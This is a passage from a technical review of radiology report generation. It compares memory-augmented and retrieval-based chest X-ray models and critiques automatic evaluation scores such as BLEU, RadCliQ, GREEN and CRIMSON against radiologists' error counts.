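*A Medical Semantic-Assisted Transformer for Radiographic Report Generation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) returns to M2's formula, adding three learned keys and values to attention in the decoder as well as the encoder. The paper describes these slots as a record of the previous generation process, but according to its formula they are ordinary learned matrices, which cannot record anything about the current report.

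Their attention replaces the softmax with ReLU, so scores of 2, 1 and −1 become weights of 2, 1 and 0. These weights need not add up to one, so a memory slot does not take weight directly from the image regions the way it does in M2. The network also multiplies queries and keys entry by entry before scoring them, to pick up finer differences between similar images.

The new attention raised BLEU-4 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.105 to 0.117. The comparison replaced the whole attention block, so the gain could come from the multiplication, the ReLU, the slots or a combination.

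### Tests by other groups

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran the released code of earlier models on MIMIC-CXR. The plain transformer scored 0.092 in BLEU-4, M2 0.101, R2Gen 0.103 and R2GenCMN 0.106. For R2Gen and R2GenCMN, all six text scores shared with the original papers match to three decimals. Newly trained networks would be unlikely to match so exactly, so the figures probably come from the published weights or tables rather than from an independent replication.

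The CIDEr scores in the same comparison are more informative because CIDEr gives little credit for stock phrases. The plain transformer scored 0.134, and the three memory models scored between 0.141 and 0.143. Wang and colleagues' baseline, which has no memory but uses image features from CLIP, scored 0.240, and its BLEU-4 of 0.105 is level with R2GenCMN's. Better image features improved the distinctive parts of the text far more than memory did.

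Nazarov, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *On the Importance of Image Encoding in Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, provide a stronger test. They rebuilt a plain transformer decoder and M2, combined each with four image encoders, and trained both on the same MIMIC-CXR images with the same settings. F1 is the average over the disease classes, and it can't be compared with R2Gen's because the set-ups differ.

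| Image encoder | BLEU-4, plain | BLEU-4, M2 | F1, plain | F1, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, trained together with the decoder | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.169 | 0.211 |
| CLIP, adapted to X-rays | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.129 | 0.116 |
| CLIP with a separate filter for each of 13 findings | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| Networks trained on 14 broad and 410 fine-grained labels | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.220 | 0.236 |

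M2 had a higher F1 than the plain decoder with three of the four encoders, but its lead shrank from 0.042 with DenseNet to 0.016 with the best encoder, where the two decoders tied on BLEU-4. Replacing DenseNet with the best encoder raised the plain decoder's F1 by 0.051, more than M2 added with any encoder. The fine-grained labels include "mild pneumonia" and "moderate cardiomegaly", so the networks trained on them had already learned distinctions that the reports would need.

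M2 differs from the plain decoder in its meshed connections as well as its memory, so even these small leads can't be credited to memory alone. The network of Delbrouck and colleagues matched M2's F1 without any memory. Together, these results suggest that learned memory brings at most a modest gain once the image encoder is good. CLIP's weak results show that a strong encoder for photographs does not necessarily suit X-rays. Nazarov and colleagues suspect that their adaptation of CLIP caused the weak results, because they trained it on the short impression sections.

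### Memory designs of 2025 and 2026

*ChestXGen* (Allaberdiev, Khan and colleagues, 2026) starts from R2GenCMN's shared memory and adds gates that set, for each token, how much of the current features and how much of the remembered context to use. The paper defines the gates' output inconsistently, as the sum of a gated input and a gated context vector in the equations but as a single gated product in the accompanying algorithm.

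ChestXGen reaches a BLEU-4 of 0.129 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.106 for R2GenCMN. In its own ablation, the same network without memory scores only 0.041, but most of this difference seems to come from an unusually weak baseline. A plain transformer reached 0.090 in R2Gen's experiments, and Nazarov and colleagues got 0.083 from a plain decoder with an ordinary DenseNet. The ablation also adds the memory and the gates together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

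Allaberdiev and colleagues conclude that their model, ChestXGen, reduces diagnostic omissions and hallucinations, but they measured only BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. This is a step back from R2Gen, which reported clinical F1 alongside its text scores six years earlier. A BLEU-4 of 0.129 does not show whether ChestXGen finds more consolidation than R2Gen did.

Other recent systems store knowledge differently. *R2GenKG* (2025) connects a language model to a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical concepts. Its BLEU-4 on IU X-Ray is 0.181, the same score Qin and Song reported three years earlier. *EATS* (2026) gives memory to a medical agent, a language model that calls other programs as tools. The experiments compare the agent with and without memory, and a chest X-ray report generator is only one of the agent's six tools.

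The field no longer centres on learned memory slots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking*, compare 30 report generators, 16 language models and nine vision-language models on CheXpert Plus, a newer collection of X-rays with reports. Their own model uses an extensively pre-trained image encoder and a large language model as the decoder. They describe recent progress in using earlier examinations, medical knowledge and retrieved reports, and in linking statements to image regions.

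## Reports retrieved from an archive as a form of memory

A generator can also use past reports as its memory. It searches an archive for X-rays that resemble the new one, then either copies their reports or gives them to a language model as context. This often raises clinical F1, but it can bring other patients' findings into the new report.

### CXR-RePaiR and nearest-neighbour search

CXR-RePaiR, which Endo, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) presented in *Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, only copies text from archived reports. According to *Benchmarking Robustness of Contrastive Learning Models for Medical Image-Report Retrieval* (2025), it can either output the single report that best fits the X-ray or assemble a new one from sentences in several of them.

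To compare an image with a text, CXR-RePaiR uses a version of CLIP trained further on MIMIC-CXR. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Training uses batches of $N$ images with their own reports. Liang, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval*, set out the loss, which for image $i$ is

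$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the image's embedding, $t_j$ is the embedding of report $j$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose a batch has two reports, and the image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own and 0.6 to the other. With $\tau=0.1$, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training lowers the loss by moving the image closer to its own report and away from the other. A second term does the same for each report against all the images.

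Before any search, the program encodes the whole archive and scales every embedding to length one. It then encodes the new X-ray the same way and takes the dot product of its embedding with each stored one, which is their cosine similarity. The entries with the highest similarity are the nearest neighbours. This resembles attention, with embeddings as keys and reports as values, except that the search returns the best matches instead of a weighted average.

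Endo and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.352 for the clinical findings in CXR-RePaiR's reports on X-rays from Stanford, matching or beating earlier generators. With a compressed archive, CXR-RePaiR produced reports 70% faster than the best generative model. It generated only the impression section, as *LaB-RAG* (2024) points out. More recent systems mostly pass the retrieved text to a language model, which could in principle leave out whatever doesn't fit the new image.

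The loss has no term for disease. Liang and colleagues trained on batches of 128 Indiana studies, of which nearly 50 would be normal, often with reports that use the same stock sentences. The loss still pushes each normal X-ray away from every normal report but its own. Anything that distinguishes one patient from another can lower the loss, including body shape or the way the image was taken.

### An experiment with relevant and mismatched reports

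In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) tested what a language model does with retrieved reports. They used LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, without training it on X-rays. They searched for reports with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on images and text from scientific articles.

The test set had 100 MIMIC-CXR studies from 27 patients, and the archive had 400 studies from 99 other patients. LLaVA wrote three reports for each test X-ray. It received only the image for the first report, the image and the reports of the three nearest neighbours for the second, and the image and reports that shared no abnormality with the patient's report for the third.

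CheXbert then labelled all the reports for 14 findings, with uncertain mentions counted as negative. Idoko and colleagues counted a retrieval-induced error when a finding appeared in the generated report and in at least one retrieved report, but not in the reference report.

| Reports given to the model | CheXbert F1 | Reports with a fabricated finding | Reports with a retrieval-induced error |
|---|---|---|---|
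| None | 0.201 | 32% | 0% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.402 | 80% | 76% |
| Mismatched | 0.043 | 98% | 98% |

Retrieving relevant reports doubled F1 but also raised the share of generated reports with a fabricated finding from 32% to 80%. An evaluation based only on F1 would have missed this increase in fabrication.

Some of the errors could match the retrieved reports by coincidence, because three full reports mention many findings. To check, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports written without retrieval with the archived reports that the model would have received. Only 18% of the reports written without retrieval contained a fabricated finding that also appeared in the archived reports, far below the 76% with retrieval.

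The wording gives even clearer evidence of copying. With relevant reports, 95% of the generated texts contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the reference. The longest copied passage in each text had a median length of 17 words and a maximum of 70. No report written from the image alone contained such a passage. The copied text included "right breast is absent" and the position of another patient's catheter.

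Retrieval was especially unreliable for X-rays without any abnormality. The test set had 28 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of the three retrieved reports was abnormal. Idoko and colleagues say this happened because similarity between embeddings depends more on anatomy and on how the image was taken than on disease. That explanation fits the training loss, but the evidence for it is indirect, since they measured how well the findings matched and not whether the retrieved X-rays shared a body shape or type of view with the test X-ray.

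The figure of 24 out of 28 also depends on retrieving three reports for each X-ray. The single nearest report was normal for 13 of the 28. If each neighbour of a normal X-ray has about an even chance of being normal, all three will be normal in about one case in eight, or 3.5 of 28, which is close to the 4 observed. The search did carry some information about disease, though, because three reports drawn at random from an archive with as few normal studies as the test set would all be normal only 2% of the time.

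Similarity did not predict harm, so discarding less similar neighbours is unlikely to be a good safeguard. The nearest neighbour's average similarity was 0.944 in cases with a retrieval-induced error and 0.941 in cases without one. Filtering by findings worked better in a simulation. Idoko and colleagues kept a report only if the findings it shared with the patient made up at least 20% of all findings that either had. This removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text and none of the useful ones. The abstract calls this "predicted pathology agreement", but the simulation used labels from the radiologist's own report, which a real system would not have. When the labels came from the model's own image-only report instead, the retained text covered only 16% of the patient's findings, down from 60%.

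### How far 100 X-rays carry

The main differences are too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. If the 28 normal studies were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 24 of 28 would be about 69% to 94%. The true interval should be wider because many studies come from the same patients. The result on similarity is even weaker because it is based partly on four groups of 25 studies, with error rates of 80%, 80%, 60% and 84% from least to most similar, so a moderate relationship could have been missed.

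The set-up also made errors likely. LLaVA recognised little in the X-rays, so most of its information about a patient came from the retrieved text. The archive was tiny compared with the full MIMIC-CXR. BiomedCLIP is also a poor choice for this search. In *RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), the retrieval system reached a macro-averaged CheXbert F1 of 26.0 over 14 findings with BiomedCLIP, against 41.0 with a CLIP model trained on chest X-rays. The LLaVA experiment is good evidence that an untrained generator copies the text it receives, but it doesn't show how often a trained one with a full archive would.

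A larger test found the same pattern, but much milder. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, trained a generator on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 3,858 images. Adding retrieved evidence raised CheXbert F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but it also raised the rate of fabricated findings from 41.5% to 46.0%. The full model also weights the image against the retrieved text for each case and predicts which findings to mention. Its fabrication rate was lower, at 39.1%, and its F1 was 0.483.

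Retrieval did not bring the same improvement on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China, when the archive still held only Boston reports. F1 was 0.071 with retrieval and 0.049 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Two physicians found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of the 22 reports. When Fan and colleagues gave the model the correct findings, F1 rose to 0.462, so the main problem was probably recognising disease in unfamiliar images.

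### Training the search on factual agreement

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, changed which reports count as a match for an X-ray. Their system, FactMM-RAG, uses RadGraph to find other patients' reports that state nearly the same facts, and trains the encoder to place the X-ray close to those reports as well as its own. A version of LLaVA then writes the new report from the image and the single best match. Unlike Idoko and colleagues, they trained LLaVA for this task.

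The table shows CheXbert F1 for five findings on 1,624 MIMIC-CXR studies. Med-MARVEL uses the same encoder as FactMM-RAG but was trained only on each patient's own image and report.

| Search method | LLaVA writes the report | Retrieved report copied unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.496 | – |
| CLIP | 0.507 | 0.341 |
| Med-MARVEL | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| Best match to the reference report | 0.972 | 0.992 |

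Training on factual agreement added 0.065 over Med-MARVEL. On X-rays from Stanford, it added only 0.021, so part of the benefit may be specific to the Boston reports.

The CLIP row qualifies the warning from Idoko and colleagues. CLIP's retrieved reports were poor, with an F1 of 0.341, yet LLaVA did slightly better with them than with none. A generator trained with retrieved text can apparently learn to ignore bad matches, although F1 alone does not show how many fabricated findings remained. When the matches were good, LLaVA added almost nothing to this score, since copying FactMM-RAG's retrieved report did just as well.

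The last row is an upper limit because each archived report was chosen by comparing it with the radiologist's answer. This row shows that the archive nearly always contains a report with the right labels for the five findings, and that the difficulty is finding it. The details match less well, with a RadGraph F1 of only 0.429 when these reports are copied unchanged.

BiomedCLIP, the search model in *When Retrieval Hurts*, scored 0.502 here, hardly better than no retrieval. (Sun and colleagues print identical scores for BiomedCLIP with and without LLaVA, so one set is probably a copying error.) Liang and colleagues tried to improve BiomedCLIP by also training it to separate normal from abnormal studies. In their preliminary experiments, more training with the contrastive loss alone had not improved results and had sometimes made them worse.

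### Retrieving phrases instead of whole reports

A whole report usually covers several findings, and a neighbour may share only one of them with the new patient. Park and colleagues therefore built RA-RRG to retrieve short phrases, such as "left retrocardiac opacity". A language model extracted about 243,000 different phrases from the training reports, leaving out comparisons with earlier X-rays. For a new image, the retriever produces up to 50 embeddings, each meant to represent one finding. It keeps those it rates as likely enough and looks up the nearest phrase for each. GPT-4o then turns the phrases into a report without seeing the image.

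Retrieving phrases instead of whole sentences raised macro-averaged CheXbert F1 over 14 findings from 37.7 to 41.2. The micro-average barely changed (57.3 and 57.2), so the gain must have come mainly from less common findings. Fabricated findings remained frequent, as only 51.7% of the findings in the retrieved phrases, and 51.9% after GPT-4o had written the text, were also in the reference reports. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4o step cannot correct a wrong retrieval. No radiologists reviewed the reports.

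*AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) ties each phrase to a place in the image. A detector draws boxes around suspected abnormalities, and for each box the program retrieves three descriptions of similar-looking boxes. It also retrieves one whole report as a template. Finally, it adds any finding present in more than six of the ten most similar X-rays. Each row of the table adds one component, and F1 is micro-averaged over CheXbert's 14 findings.

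| Version | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 0.543 | 0.139 |
| Plus template report | 0.548 | 0.145 |
| Plus phrases | 0.526 | 0.221 |
| Plus vote among neighbours | 0.582 | 0.226 |
| Plus image features and training of the language model | 0.630 | 0.352 |

The phrases made the descriptions more detailed, as the rise in RadGraph F1 shows, but lowered agreement on which findings were present. The vote more than offset this loss, adding 1,087 correct findings and 625 false ones across the 3,403 test images. It worked well for pleural effusion (422 correct, 186 false) but badly for consolidation (11 correct, 33 false). A rare finding seldom appears in seven of ten neighbours unless they are very well chosen, so a vote is unlikely to solve R2Gen's problem with consolidation.

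### Reading what the memory contains

An advantage of retrieved reports over learned slots is that people can read them. Idoko and colleagues could trace a 17-word passage to another patient's report because the memory consisted of text. They could also swap in mismatched reports and observe the effect without retraining. M2's slots are lists of numbers, and finding out what they contribute takes experiments on the network.

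Reading a retrieved report doesn't show how the generator used it. A finding could come from the archive, the image or both, and Idoko and colleagues leave individual cases to manual review.

An example from *AR-RRG* shows why the source of a finding matters. An intensive-care patient had a breathing tube, a stomach tube and a catheter in a neck vein. The detector does not cover such devices, and the report generated without the vote included the sentence "No support devices are present". With the vote, the report correctly named all three and described them as "visualized", although the program had inferred them from similar patients. A radiologist could discover this with access to the ten neighbours, but not from the finished report alone.

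## How radiologists' error counts compare with automatic scores

The evidence for learned memory, factual rewards and retrieval consists mostly of automatic scores, which are useful only if reports with better scores contain fewer errors. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) provides error counts by six radiologists that can be used to check this. Older scores such as BLEU and RadGraph F1 agree only moderately with these counts, while newer scores, which use a language model to look for errors, agree better.

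### Six radiologists and 200 pairs of reports

Yu and colleagues drew 50 studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set. For each study, they searched the training set for the report most similar to the reference, once with each of four scores: BLEU-2, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity. CheXbert similarity compares the vectors that the labeller computes for two reports. The searches gave 200 pairs of reference and substitute reports. Radiologists had written the substitutes for other patients, so none of the text came from a generator.

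Errors are easier to count in close matches, because two unrelated reports differ almost everywhere. Close matches also show what each score fails to measure. In one case, the reference report listed low lung volumes, crowded vessel markings and atelectasis at both lung bases. The best match by BERTScore mentioned the low volumes and the atelectasis, but the best match by RadGraph F1 mentioned only the low volumes.

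The radiologists did not know which score had selected which report. They counted errors in six categories: fabricated findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons with an earlier X-ray that are not in the reference, and missing comparisons that describe a change. In each category, they counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. They worked from the reports alone, so an "error" means a difference from the reference, whatever the X-ray shows.

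The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the substitute reports two at a time. The score and the radiologists agree on a pair if the report with the better score also has fewer errors. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. A τ of 0 is chance level, and 0.5 means they agree on three pairs out of four.

| Score | τ with all errors | τ with significant errors |
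|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

BLEU, which ignores meaning, did nearly as well as RadGraph F1. The ranking of the four scores is also less certain than the reported 95% confidence intervals suggest. These are only about 0.006 wide, which is implausibly narrow for 50 studies. The width is consistent with an interval for the average τ across the team's 1,000 resamples of the data. An interval for τ itself would be about √1000, or 32, times as wide, so BERTScore's would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which includes the values of all the other scores.

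The differences are clearer within individual error categories. Reports selected by BLEU contained an average of 0.81 fabricated findings, against 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph F1. Reports selected by CheXbert similarity had about twice as many wrong locations as those selected by BLEU (0.23 against 0.11), as expected, since CheXbert doesn't record location. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

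### RadCliQ and the rank of M2

The team also applied the four scores to five existing generators, including M2, R2Gen and CXR-RePaiR, and to a baseline that picks a random training report. BLEU and RadGraph F1 placed every generator above the random reports, but BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not, even though BERTScore had agreed best with the radiologists. A score that ranks close matches well can evidently still fail on the poorer reports that generators write. Yu and colleagues caution that their substitutes may not represent reports that differ greatly from the reference.

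They therefore built a combined score, RadCliQ, from BLEU and RadGraph F1. A linear regression on the 200 pairs predicts how many errors the radiologists would count:

$$\text{predicted errors}=1.642-0.559\,z_{\text{BLEU}}-0.526\,z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a report's score lies above the average. A report with average scores on both measures gets 1.64 predicted errors, and one that is one standard deviation above average on both gets 0.56. The two weights are nearly equal, so this "clinical" score depends about as much on shared wording as on medical terms.

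RadCliQ's correlation with the radiologists' total error count was τ = 0.522, slightly above BERTScore's 0.500. The team apparently measured this on the same pairs they had used to fit RadCliQ's regression, which favours RadCliQ.

M2 was the best of the five generators by RadCliQ, with 5.5% fewer predicted errors than the random reports. CXR-RePaiR came second with 2.6%, and R2Gen was not in the top three. M2 also led on BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1. Its lead agrees with the two radiologists who preferred M2 to R2Gen in the comparison by Miura and colleagues. However, M2's margin over a random report from another patient is tiny. Its RadGraph F1 was 0.110, while the best match in the training set averaged 0.677.

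The test may have put the generators at a disadvantage, because its references were impression sections, whereas M2's X-ray version and R2Gen were designed to write findings. The radiologists also never counted errors in the generators' own reports, so the ranking is reliable only if the automatic scores are.

The scores that make up RadCliQ have since changed, so two RadCliQ values are comparable only if they come from the same version. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review, describes RadCliQ as a combination of all four scores. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard, includes RadCliQ among its measures.

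### Reports written without an image

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing what a program would score if it ignored the X-ray. Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, tested this on IU X-Ray by using the same report for every patient, assembled from common sentences about normal findings. AUC in the table measures how well a method separates patients with a finding from those without, averaged over the CheXpert labeller's 14 observations. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

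| Method | Uses the image | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same normal report for everyone | no | 0.455 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.500 |
| Random training report | no | 0.362 | 0.075 | 0.112 | 0.508 |
| 50 most common words in random order | no | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.509 |
| Report of the most similar X-ray | yes | 0.383 | 0.100 | 0.230 | 0.518 |
| Trained encoder-decoder network | yes | 0.379 | 0.117 | 0.284 | 0.505 |

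The constant report had the highest BLEU and CIDEr-D scores of the five methods. Copying the report of the most similar X-ray had a far lower BLEU-4 score, though it was the only method that showed even a slight ability to tell patients apart. In one example from the paper, the patient had an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs. The constant report called the heart normal and the lungs clear, but still got a BLEU score of 0.56 because its sentence about the pleura and much of its other wording matched the reference report.

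The constant report's BLEU-4 of 0.165 matches R2Gen's score on IU X-Ray, where a plain transformer scored 0.135. The test sets and text preparation probably differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a model could achieve all of R2Gen's improvement over the plain transformer by writing more typical reports, without detecting anything more in the X-rays, so the BLEU gain on this dataset is not evidence of better diagnosis.

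Babar and colleagues, whose image-free model beat an older captioning network, also designed fixed reports that give every patient the same text and aim for a high score. One method tries each training report in this role and keeps the highest-scoring one. Another joins the most common words using the most common word pairs, which raises BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 even if the result is ungrammatical. *Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2020) recommends a wider range of baselines, including random reports, nearest neighbours and simple language models that predict each word from the few before it.

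Clinical F1 also has an image-free baseline, though papers rarely give it: the score for reporting all five of the usual findings for every patient. On the test set Miura and colleagues used, these findings were present in 23.1% of the possible cases, so this approach would have a precision of 23.1%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 37.5. R2Gen scored below this baseline, at 34.6. M2 scored well above it even with cross-entropy training alone (44.7), so its F1 reflects some information from the image.

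### Language models that look for errors

Since 2024, several groups have used language models to compare two reports and list the errors, as the ReXVal radiologists did. GREEN, the best known of the resulting scores, uses a language model trained for this task. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) compares GREEN with older scores and with its own score, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It reports τ between each score and the number of significant errors in ReXVal, calculated separately for the four groups of 50 substitute reports.

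| Score | Lowest τ of the four groups | Highest τ |
|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ (version 1) | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| BLEU | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| CheXbert | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| GREEN, number of errors only | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CRIMSON, errors weighted by severity | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Both language-model scores agree with the radiologists better than most older scores do. But GREEN's plain error count had a higher τ than the final CRIMSON score in all four groups. CRIMSON's weighted error count also did better than its final score, so converting errors to a score seems to lose information. With 50 reports per group, the confidence intervals are wide (0.45 to 0.75 for CRIMSON's lowest value), and most of these differences could be due to chance.

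RadCliQ's last place is suspicious. Its developers fitted it to these same error counts, so it should do at least as well as the scores it combines. A difference in how the software calculates it may explain the low ranking.

CRIMSON's main innovation is to weight findings by their consequences. The language model extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight $w$ of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it should change treatment but isn't urgent, 0.25 if it has little effect on care, and 0 if it is expected or harmless. The patient's age and the reason for the X-ray can change the weight. For example, calcium in the aorta gets a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may need attention in a 25-year-old.

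A finding that appears in both reports earns its weight, minus a penalty for wrong details. Each significant error of detail, such as the wrong side, adds 0.5 to a penalty $E_i$. With $F$ as the total weight of fabricated findings and $W$ as the total weight of the findings in the reference, the score is

$$S=\frac{C-F}{W},\qquad C=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{w_i}{w_i+E_i}$$

If $F$ exceeds $C$, the score is instead $-A/(1+A)$, where $A=F-C$, so it stays above −1. Suppose the reference describes a moderate pleural effusion (weight 0.5) and a tension pneumothorax (weight 1), a life-threatening form of collapsed lung that presses on the heart.

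| Generated report | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both findings, effusion on the wrong side | (1 + 0.25) / 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Effusion only | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Normal | 0 / 1.5 | 0 |
| Only a consolidation that the reference doesn't mention | −0.5 / (1 + 0.5) | −0.33 |

CRIMSON's zero point addresses the problem of a system that gives every patient the same normal report, at least for patients with disease. For a healthy patient, a normal report scores 1. In the Indiana collection, 41% of the reports are normal, so such a system would average at least 0.41. A CRIMSON average therefore still needs to be reported with that baseline.

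How the formula scores wrong details is also debatable. A report that puts a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side still gets two-thirds of the credit for that finding. Baharoon and colleagues argue that partial credit is justified because a correct detection directs the radiologist's attention to the problem. That is reasonable if a radiologist will check the draft against the image, but much less so if someone might act on the text alone.

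The same team wrote RadJudge, a set of 30 test cases, to expose the failures of existing scores. A score passes a case if it ranks the candidate reports as three chest radiologists did, or gives them nearly equal values where the radiologists saw no clinical difference. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN 10, CheXbert 8, RadGraph F1 5 and BLEU 4. GREEN passed all three cases about wrong locations but failed every case about fabricated findings, normal findings, clinical importance and patient context.

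These cases show real weaknesses, but the selection favours CRIMSON. The team chose them to illustrate the principles behind it, and several depend on the patient's age or symptoms, which the other scores don't use as input. In a more independent test, three radiologists rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, two candidate reports for each of 100 references. CRIMSON's scores again agreed most closely with the radiologists' preferences, almost as closely as the radiologists agreed with one another.

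Language models also count errors differently from radiologists. In *From Revisions to Insights*, GPT-4 counted significantly more errors in the ReXVal reports than the radiologists did, and its counts correlated only moderately with theirs (r = 0.58 for significant errors). The extra errors could be false alarms or real differences that the radiologists overlooked or considered trivial. If a language model counts an average of two errors per report, a radiologist would not necessarily find two.

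GPT-5.2's answers can also vary between runs, so Baharoon and colleagues averaged five. Hospitals may be unable to send patient reports to an outside company, so the team trained MedGemma, an open Google model that can run locally, to imitate CRIMSON. It assigned the same severity as the three radiologists to 74% to 80% of the errors that both had identified, compared with 75% to 82% for GPT-5.2.

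### CogRad: high text overlap, low RadGraph F1

New papers still feature BLEU scores prominently, even though better scores exist. A recent example is the generator that Khan, Maqsood and colleagues presented in *CogRad* in July 2026. One module estimates the probability of 14 diseases and marks suspicious regions, and a second examines those regions more closely. A third passes the results to a language model with seven billion parameters, which writes the report. A fourth rates each sentence and can have the report rewritten up to twice.

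| Measure | CheXpert Plus | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, best competing system | 0.109 | 0.196 |
| BLEU-4, CogRad | 0.316 | 0.201 |
| RadGraph F1, CogRad | 0.162 | 0.316 |
| CheXbert F1 over 14 findings, CogRad | 0.330 | 0.287 |
| Stated findings absent from the reference | 44.1% | 43.7% |
| Reference findings missed | 40.9% | 43.9% |

On CheXpert Plus, CogRad's BLEU-4 is almost three times the best earlier result and well above its score on IU X-Ray, but its RadGraph F1 is only half as high as on IU X-Ray. More than two in five of the findings CogRad states are not in the reference. Khan and colleagues point this out and warn against treating the text-overlap scores as a measure of clinical quality.

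*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports that recent generators typically have a RadGraph F1 between 0.15 and 0.49, so 0.162 is near the bottom. The program that extracts the terms makes mistakes, so a faithful report worded differently from the reference would lose points. The paper argues that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1 for this reason, but an exact copy of the reference would score 1, since the program would make the same mistakes in both. Khan and colleagues give no RadGraph F1 for competing systems, so their results don't show whether CogRad's reports are more or less accurate than those of the systems it beat on BLEU.

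The high BLEU-4 is more likely to come from a different test set or different text preparation than from the disease probabilities fed to the language model, which Khan and colleagues consider the main cause. They divided CheXpert Plus into training and test patients themselves and took the competing scores from earlier papers. In their ablation, BLEU-4 on CheXpert Plus was still 0.312 without the training signal for the disease probabilities and 0.310 without the one for the sentence checker, so neither signal comes close to explaining a lead of 0.207.

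The scores also suggest repeated stock text. CogRad's BLEU-4 is 74% of its BLEU-1, compared with 29% for the best competing system, so most of CogRad's matching words must belong to long identical passages. CogRad's lead is smaller on CIDEr, which gives little credit for common phrases, at 0.322 against 0.221.

The sentence checker's training may explain why so many fabricated findings remain, even though it is meant to prevent them. According to the published loss, the checker trains only on the radiologists' own reports, with a target of 0.9 for every token. It gets no false sentences with a low target, so it could satisfy this part of the loss by approving everything.

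### When the reference report is incomplete

Like the older scores, GREEN and CRIMSON still treat the reference report as correct. Suppose reference reports omit 10% of visible findings. A generator that reported every visible finding would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.90, giving an F1 of 0.95. A generator that made the same omissions as the reference reports would score 1. Using such a score as a training reward therefore trains the model to omit the same findings that radiologists do.

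Measuring how often reference reports are wrong is hard because the usual check is another radiologist, and radiologists disagree. The ReXVal team defined its error categories in detail to make the counts objective, but its six radiologists often counted different numbers of errors in the same report. All six were co-investigators in the study, so radiologists unconnected to it might have disagreed even more. Averaging their counts reduces this noise, but it cannot reveal a finding that the reference omits, because none of the six worked from the images.

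The 3–5% discrepancy rate that Sloan and colleagues cite for radiologists is far too low to account for CogRad's 44%, but the two figures measure different things. A discrepancy rate counts reports that another radiologist would dispute, and few would dispute a report for leaving out a slightly curved spine. Such harmless omissions are probably much more common than errors, and they are the kind that CRIMSON handles best. It gives expected and benign findings a weight of zero because radiologists differ so much in whether they mention them. It would still penalize a generator for reporting a real nodule that the radiologist missed.

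*Image-aware evaluation of generated medical reports* introduces VLScore, which measures the similarity of two reports while taking the X-ray into account. Its agreement with radiologists is notable, but they had marked the errors used in the test by comparing pairs of reports, so the test can't show whether VLScore would recognise a correct finding that the reference lacks. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* has the same limit because it also counts errors against the reference. It extends the ReXVal method to IU X-Ray, with two radiologists and eight error categories.

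*ReFiSco* has experts evaluate the original radiologists' reports from MIMIC-CXR as well as reports from two retrieval systems, including CXR-RePaiR. The systems' error rates can then be compared with a human error rate instead of an assumed rate of zero. However, this method requires experts for every new set of reports, an expense that automatic scores are meant to avoid.

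## Comparisons with earlier X-rays that the model never saw

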